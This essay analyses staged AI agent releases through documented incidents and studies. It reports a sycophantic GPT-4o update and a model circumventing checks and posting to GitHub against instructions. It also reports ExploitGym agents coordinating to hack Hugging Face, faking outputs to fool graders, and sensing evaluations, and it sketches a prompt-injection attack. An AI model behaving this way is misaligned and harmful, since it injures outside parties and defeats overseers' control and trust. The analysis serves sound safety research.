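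Incident databases inherit these problems and can add their own. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary labeled as AI-generated and attributes the intrusions to a malfunction of the models caused by the misconfigured tests. Anthropic says the models did what they were instructed to do in the tests. A researcher counting incidents by cause could put this one under faulty models or faulty testing, depending on which description they read.

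Initial official accounts can also be incomplete. In September, Marles said the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared entirely normal and had involved only public information. One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A timeline that Information Age published in December includes the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute. Both accounts can be true, since the attempt failed, but Marles's gave a milder picture of what the agent had been doing.

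Anthropic, unusually, published how many runs it reviewed as well as how many led to intrusions. Of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, six did, or about one in 23,500. A canary of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including one. Four of the six came from the same scenario, so the six are closer to three independent observations. The rate doesn't apply to the shop's agent, because the models in these runs were told to break into something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked them after release.

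Mandatory incident reporting alone wouldn't provide this number for other companies. OpenAI has said only that the review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs.

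## Limited deployment at OpenAI: failures caught, missed and spread between agents

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of three failures in which limited exposure should have kept the damage small. A small trial of a ChatGPT update missed its main fault. A restricted internal release caught a model acting against instructions, but only after one of its actions had become public. In a test that involved no customers, hundreds of agents broke into another company. OpenAI has an interest in how these failures are perceived, but its accounts give dates and describe the earlier checks, so readers can see what each stage caught.

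### An update that users liked

OpenAI began updating the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of math, coding and conversation, which generally looked good, and safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had no release test for sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it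 based on their reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because the fault was common enough that a few hundred conversations should have contained many examples. But the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with, so the fault improved the results.

The training had the same weakness, because the update added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The company then judged the trial by the same kind of rating, so the trial could miss a problem that the ratings had helped cause, just as the shop's second model misses the refund errors the first one makes. If the shop trained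 its agent on customer satisfaction, the agent might learn to refund anyone who complained. A canary judged on satisfaction would then score higher than the control, and the shop would find the problem only in its accounts.

OpenAI monitored the full release for two days and knew by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable, so most users had the faulty version for three or four days.

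The rollback restored the old model, but it couldn't undo what people had already done because of the new one's responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 of them had made a bad decision because the model encouraged it, that would be 5,000 people. This version of ChatGPT could have lasting effects without permission to issue refunds or delete records, because its users could act on what it said.

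OpenAI had not counted its testers' unease as a failed check, although that unease was its only warning. It has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block a release over a behavioral problem even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI let a limited group of its staff use a model built to work for very long periods without supervision. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that the model often kept looking for a way past technical restrictions, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

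On one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get them. An automatic check blocked it, but the model got past the check in several steps and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed this kind of behavior.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It had found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions late in a long session, so it trained this model to keep following them. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. OpenAI then reran the model in recreations of some of the situations where it had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention.

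OpenAI argues that this experience supports what it calls iterative deployment, which is close to progressive delivery. It reasons that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and test conditions never quite match real use, so a company should use what it learns from a small, monitored release to improve its tests before it widens access. The case is good evidence for this argument, because the limited release found a kind of failure that testing had missed, and OpenAI acted on it before more people had the model. It probably helped that OpenAI was watching the model's actions, while the GPT-4o trial had relied on users' approval.

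The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI tested the safeguards on situations it already knew about, and it concedes that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat the same misbehavior in a replay. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. But one missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. By the same standard, a shop would rate its agent's attempt to delete every order as minor if the attempt failed because the database was busy.

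### Judging a whole trajectory

Most controls judge single actions, but the monitor that OpenAI added judges the whole trajectory. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without a clerk's approval. A customer wants $120 back for a coat, and the agent sends three refunds, of $50, $50 and $20. Each is within the limit, so a check on single actions passes them all. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect that the agent has refunded $120 on one order without approval.

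The shop would have to decide how often the monitor reads. Suppose a long conversation has 200 steps of 500 words each. If the monitor rereads everything after every step, it reads

$$500 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} \approx 10 \text{ million words}$$

to check a conversation of 100,000. If it reads only after every 20th step, the total falls to 550,000 words, but the agent can complete 19 steps between checks, which is ample time to send three refunds. A running summary would be cheaper still, although it might leave out the first refund.

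The other problem is false alarms. Suppose 20 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations go badly wrong, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 19 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so a clerk checking them would find nothing wrong about five times out of six. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less. A company that does this has to check that the monitor doesn't start missing more real failures.

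### The posting that stayed public

One failure in the long-horizon release left a trace that OpenAI couldn't remove. OpenAI had tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions, however, tell participants to submit their work on GitHub. The model found a real improvement, spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside networks, and then submitted its result publicly on GitHub.

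OpenAI quickly closed the submission. But according to a footnote to the July 20 post, several contestants had already seen the result and used it, and six successive world-record entries cite it, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the same contest. The model read the submission, built on it and credited it.

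The consequences were mild and arguably good, since other people learned a better way to train a model. But the posting could not be undone, and closing the page would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer's address or a trade secret. Limiting the number of OpenAI employees with access to the model did not limit how many people could read a public page.

The episode supports only part of OpenAI's argument. Through the limited release, OpenAI discovered a fault while the number of users was small. But the fault's effects still reached outside the company, because the model could access the internet when it tried hard enough. Preventing that would have required a restriction the model couldn't get around.

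### The Hugging Face intrusion, by date

A day after OpenAI published its case for iterative deployment, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without direct access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, makes it possible to reconstruct the sequence:

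| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | In a training run, an agent leaves a message on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file | 68 |
| May 26 | Agents get onto the internet against their restrictions. Around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access | 54 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they don't need to stop it | 22 |
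| July 5 | After the agents' activity crashes the shared service, OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials | 14 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service | 12 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | 11 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | 8 to 6 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
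| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping the tests | 0 |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or data sets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and that the only customer content the agents had opened was five data sets that seemed related to the tests. As with the disclosures in the earlier intrusions, Hugging Face couldn't take back the copied code.

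The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### Signs that nobody put together

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had no measurement that would have shown the fault. Before the Hugging Face intrusion it had several warnings, but they reached different people. One team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, two weeks before the compromise, the on-call staff knew that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages but let the run continue. When the service crashed in July, the leaders handling the shutdown didn't understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered. They treated the episode as a security fault, closed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed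 the tests to resume. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models turning to unacceptable methods on hard tasks.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of its data. The alert two days later concerned the break-in at OpenAI, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two on July 20, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found. If the agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI, it might have taken longer to learn what they had done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging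 Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

In the formula for the harm a canary does, *T* runs until the team stops the release, so an alert that staff set aside doesn't shorten it. Even on July 19, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, and the agents read the 956 secrets during that time. They could work much faster than the people watching them. At Hugging Face they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A two-day observation window, which might suit a change to a price page, would have ended long after that.

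Comparing test scores from before and after the attack would not have revealed it either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce an answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader didn't check for this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the effort did not raise the agents' scores.

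OpenAI now runs monitors that read the models' written reasoning and actions during such tests, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff receive a severe alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. This reverses the default of June 27, which was to continue when in doubt. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this behavior after studying the incident, and the next failure may look different.

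Faster alerts also need a person or system to stop the run. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and IBTimes UK reports that the complaint describes another escape on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the agent within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this allegation.

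A monitor of whole trajectories also depends on an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had made a step's output look different from what really happened. All the examples they saw were small trials in which the agents meant to fool the automatic grader, not people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may refer to different logs. Either way, the shop should keep its agent's log somewhere the agent can't write to, just as it should keep its backups under a separate account.

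### What the July 5 shutdown left in place

The shutdown served as a rollback of the shared service. Engineers removed the exposed credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found a new way to the internet and built another board.

The engineers had not changed the model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and get online, and later found that probing of the surrounding systems had increased over one of the training runs. Some of that probing had earned rewards. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got access to the original, copied it and received a positive score. Restoring the service couldn't remove habits the model had learned in training. OpenAI stopped all use of the model on July 25, 20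 days after the shutdown.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that agents had left in shared storage during the first attack, and used them to regain administrator access. The shop could have the same problem if its agent wrote notes on order records. If a faulty version added the note "refund any late parcel without checking" to 300 orders before the shop rolled it back, the old version would still read those notes and might follow them.

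### How 700 agents joined one attack

On July 8 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym tasks. One agent decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were taking part, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it quickly.

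These failures were far from independent, for two reasons. The agents had the same kind of problem, and then they influenced one another.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. A canary that received mostly easy tasks might not have revealed the problem. For the shop, the equivalent would be a customer whose parcel neither the carrier nor the warehouse can trace. The agent can't solve such a case, and every copy that gets one is likely to try the same bad solution.

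The behavior then spread through messages between agents. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the code, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated it as permission and continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, but their refusals didn't stop the attack.

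With the design effect in mind, 700 agents that read the same messages are much closer to one observation than to 700. Communication also makes a small release a poor guide to a large one, because contacts between agents grow faster than the number of agents. Among *n* conversations there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. The shop's 10,000 daily conversations make about 50 million pairs, and the 500 in its canary make about 125,000. Suppose that in one pair out of every 10 million, one agent picks up a harmful instruction that the other left on a record. The full release would see about five such cases a day, and the canary one every 80 days. With 5% of the traffic, the canary has only 0.25% of the pairs. This estimate assumes that agents meet at random. A message board spreads instructions faster, because everyone who arrives later can read what earlier agents wrote.

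Wijk and colleagues studied only the 1,200 agents that found the board, a minority of those OpenAI started. Their numbers are therefore better evidence of how agents behave once they are in contact than of how often agents make contact. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment and had access to over a thousand transcripts. They looked mostly at July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

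The shop could keep its canary's notes separate from everyone else's, so that a bad instruction couldn't spread beyond the 5%. This would also protect the control group. But the canary would then provide even less evidence of what happens when thousands of agents share records, and the shop would find out only after widening the release.

### Do failures in a research test count?

One could reply that the Hugging Face intrusion has little to do with progressive delivery, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. It had asked the agents to break into software, given some of them far more computing time than its customers get, and switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that it had also left off the safeguards described in its July 20 post about long-horizon models, because it wanted to measure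 the models' full capabilities.

OpenAI has some evidence that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the transcripts OpenAI tried it on. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, and the independent investigators didn't examine the safeguards. The results are still a good reason not to assume that customers' agents would join such an attack at the same rate.

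A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough at the scale of the test. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents and 700 joined the attack, the same reduction would leave seven. Seven agents would have achieved much less than 700 working together, but a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and later found the first way into the company's servers. The problem also extended beyond the research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the investigation, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, although it ran without its usual safeguards in the test.

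The other two cases also show limits to the reply. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o to the public after running its full set of product checks. The long-horizon model got past its restrictions while employees were using it under monitoring. In both cases, active safeguards missed a kind of behavior that nobody had thought to test for.

The reply also leaves out how many agents a research test can involve. OpenAI limited its long-horizon release to a group of staff and later released its Astra model in stages. But its July test ran tens of thousands of agents at once, with fewer protections than customers' agents have, so this pre-release test had a larger exposure than many canary releases. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, 27 of which it had made public. These were not necessarily successful attacks,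 and no court has examined the figure. If it is roughly right, a company that releases to customers in stages should also test in stages, starting with a few agents that share no services and adding more only after people have read what the first ones did.

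## Experiments on whether agents behave the same when conditions change

The shop widens its release because it expects the agent to treat the next 9,500 customers much as it treated the first 500. Researchers have tested parts of that expectation by repeating tasks, rewording them, changing the tools or instructions, and checking whether models recognize when they are being tested.

### The same task, several times

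Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test that resembles the shop's situation. A language model plays a customer of a store or an airline, and the agent has to look up records, follow a written policy and make changes such as refunds. A program then compares the final database with the only correct result. Customer service agents get the same kind of request over and over, so Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at one task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is

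$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved 61% of the store tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task on all eight attempts, was just under 25%. Later models are substantially more accurate, but the gap between these two scores is still instructive. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so some tasks must have been far easier for it than others.

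Two agents that both average 90% success can need different checks. Suppose one agent fails on every request to split a refund between two cards, and these make up a tenth of all requests. An engineer who reads one of those conversations will find the fault. The other agent fails one time in ten on every kind of request. An engineer who reads eight of its conversations about split refunds has a 43% chance of seeing no mistake.

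An overall success rate can also hide how much individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, through the same tests five times. Its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But on an automatic check of the result, 15 of the 32 test cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so a stronger model's results might vary less.

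The broadest comparison comes from Princeton, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, they score its consistency as

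$$(2p-1)^2$$

This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64.

Consistency was low across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines consistency with how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. This score rose only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy improved much more. The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always choose the same one.

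The trend may be flat partly because most models already scored near the maximum on some of the changed conditions, leaving little room to improve. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Still, the study gives the shop a good reason to repeat its canary when it moves to a more capable model, even one with a higher average score.

The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but carry them out in a different order. At the shop, a confirmation email could sometimes go out before the refund. The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that each step of a trajectory affects the next, so a small early difference can change the path and the outcome.

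Five runs per task can reveal frequent inconsistency but not rare failures. An agent with a 90% success rate will pass all five runs, and so look perfectly consistent, 59% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, and they warn that this may overstate how reliable an agent is at more typical settings.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 four runs at improving on published scientific results for each of six problems. Improvements from routine engineering reappeared in run after run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. Looking up an order is closer to routine engineering, so the shop can probably trust a canary more for lookups than for unusual complaints.

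### Wording, tools and instructions

Rabanser and colleagues also paraphrased every request five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and altered details such as field names and data formats. For each change, they divided the new accuracy by the original accuracy and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, but paraphrasing hurt some models much more than others, and the newest models handled it only modestly better.

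This result is awkward for a rollout that expands by region. Engineers routinely rehearse tool failures, but customers in a new region phrase requests differently. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly for a month could still mishandle "end my plan". The study also tested fairly mild changes, whereas a real supplier might replace its whole tracking system.

Yao and colleagues tested a larger change by removing the written policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the store tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the store tasks, so a good score there was weak evidence that the agent followed the policy. If the shop has an unusual rule, such as sending every refund on a gift card to a clerk, a canary made up of ordinary refunds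 will give little evidence of whether the agent follows it.

Adding instructions can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The table gives the share of runs with each harmful outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
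|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI made the tasks tricky on purpose, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. But the policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths, which means much of its good behavior depended on a set of instructions. If Sol lost track of them late in a long session, as OpenAI's models have done, its behavior could move back toward the rates in the first column. A canary of short conversations would probably miss that change.

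The effect of length alone is hard to measure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calculates pass^k separately for tasks of different durations, but longer tasks usually involve more decisions as well as more text. Yao and colleagues found that store tasks requiring more database changes were harder. To isolate length, the shop could give its agent the same refund request at the start of a conversation and after 100 messages about other orders, and compare the results.

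A team also needs to know why an agent is inconsistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes among randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan. If the shop's policy says "recent orders" without defining "recent", a clearer policy would help more than a larger canary.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

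A model may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked nine models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

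*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the best of those models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each did better than their predecessors. Every model used as a judge tended to see transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so a judge's score depends partly on which model produced the transcripts. Asking a model directly whether it is reading a test also gives only an upper limit on how well it would recognize one unprompted, since it may never consider the question.

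Other researchers have counted how often models raise the question unprompted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of OpenAI's o3. During a stretch of capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero. OpenAI explains in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this training included no alignment tests.

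The same post also describes metagaming, a broader behavior in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. In one test, this reasoning increased over training when the model learned that a high score would block its release, but not when a low score would block it. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 20.6%, because OpenAI measured different things in different models.

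Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models:

- **Claude Mythos Preview.** *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that Anthropic found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.** Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.
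- **Claude Mythos 5.** *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the card, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical commentary, reports that the model reasoned about grading in at least half of one set of safety tests.

The companies measure these rates differently, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. The rates also don't show how much a model's behavior depends on whether it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic weakened one of Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behavior rose moderately but stayed below the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found only modest effects on behavior.

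The Astra tests in that commentary show how hard the question is to settle. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the assignment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra also held back when it wrote nothing about grading, which suggests that it wasn't behaving well only because it had noticed a grader. But a model can recognize a test without writing about it, and OpenAI acknowledges that zero attacks in this test do not establish that Astra respects every boundary in real settings.

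### Live canaries and rehearsals

A live canary largely avoids this problem because its customers are real. Even if the agent wrongly suspects a test, its behavior is what those customers experience. The problem returns when the shop first tries a new permission, such as deleting records, on invented customers, because the agent would then be right to suspect a test.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how well models can tell simulated tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reran tasks that institute staff had given to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a simulated environment. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models found the tests easier to spot when the simulated task gave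 them a chance to sabotage safety research.

Souly and colleagues think it may be unavoidable that models recognize tests of high-stakes tasks, however realistic the surroundings, because they rarely face such tasks in real use. The shop can test the agent on order lookups by replaying last week's conversations. It has no past conversations in which the agent could delete a year of orders, so it has to invent them, as Anthropic did with the staged crises in its agentic misalignment study.

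Suppose the agent would make a wrong deletion in one of every 100 real cases, but recognizes 90% of rehearsals as tests and makes no mistakes in those. In 1,000 rehearsals, the shop should expect one wrong deletion instead of ten, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Those rehearsals provide only as much evidence as 100 real cases, so by the rule of three a clean result excludes only failure rates above 3%. The shop doesn't know what share of rehearsals the agent recognizes, so it can't reliably correct for this.

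A model may also behave worse if it thinks it is in a test and its actions have no consequences, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. A test can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

Awareness of monitoring could also matter in a live canary. OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check may behave worse when it thinks nobody will. Suppose a clerk reviews every refund in the shop's canary and leaves comments on the order records, where the agent can read them. The comments would stop when the release widened, and the agent might conclude that the checks had stopped too. The shop should hide such differences from the agent.

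Rehearsals are still useful. Models could barely tell the institute's simulated routine work from real work, which is good evidence that tests can represent routine work. OpenAI also simulated Astra's release to its own staff, using more than 54,000 of their coding tasks, and found about 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behavior than with Sol. OpenAI treats this result as a signal about internal use, since outside customers have different tasks.

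Live canaries can catch problems that tests miss. The shop can let its agent issue refunds of up to $20, try this with 500 real customers and learn how the agent handles small refunds. This can correct a misleading rehearsal while limiting the shop's losses. The shop can't safely test permission to delete the order history on live data, so it has to rely on rehearsals, which the agent is more likely to recognize as tests.

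## Experiments with attackers: why early users may not reveal adversarial failures

The shop's canary customers are real people, so the agent can't recognize them as a test. But nearly all of them are honest people asking about a refund or a missing parcel, and their conversations don't show how the agent treats a dishonest customer. Attackers choose which agents to attack and when, so a random 5% of customers may not include any. They also write another message if the first one fails. The 3/n bound on failure rates assumes that later conversations will resemble earlier ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who arrive after the canary.

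### Text that gives the agent orders

The shop's agent reads a lot of text from outside the shop, including customers' emails, carriers' notes and product reviews. Its language model receives this text along with the shop's instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose someone posts a review of a lamp, worded like a notice from the shop's management, that tells the agent to add $40 of store credit to the reviewer's account. Whenever a customer asks about the lamp, the agent reads the review and may add the credit.

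Security researchers call this an indirect injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. The customer did nothing wrong and may get a helpful answer about the lamp, so the shop's usual metrics would look normal.

### When an attack is worth the trouble

Let *N* be the number of conversations the agent would handle at full release for as long as an attack keeps working, *s* the share of traffic it actually gets, *g* the attacker's average gain per conversation and *C* the cost of finding an attack that works. Someone who wants money will bother only if

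$$N \times s \times g > C$$

Suppose the lamp review would work in one conversation in 500, which makes *g* eight cents, and the shop would take ten days to notice. At full release the agent handles 100,000 conversations in that time, so the attacker gains $8,000, compared with $80 at 1% of traffic. If finding wording that works takes $2,000 worth of effort, the attack is profitable only once the agent serves more than 25% of customers. A rollout that went from 1% to 10% to everyone would therefore complete both early stages before this attacker had a financial reason to act.

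The condition is crude because some people attack for fun or out of spite, and one valuable target, such as a chief executive's email account, can make an attack worthwhile at any traffic share. Copying an existing attack also reduces *C* to almost nothing, so a canary may well face attacks that already work elsewhere, but it is much less likely to face new ones. Even an attacker who finds a new one early has a reason to save it for the full release, because using it on the canary would alert the shop.

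### What happens when attackers are paid to come

Public contests avoid the problem of the small prize by paying attackers. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 to people who could make agents break their own rules. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation.

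Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attack made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios. Because these attacks had already worked, the rates apply to attackers who copy others rather than start from nothing.

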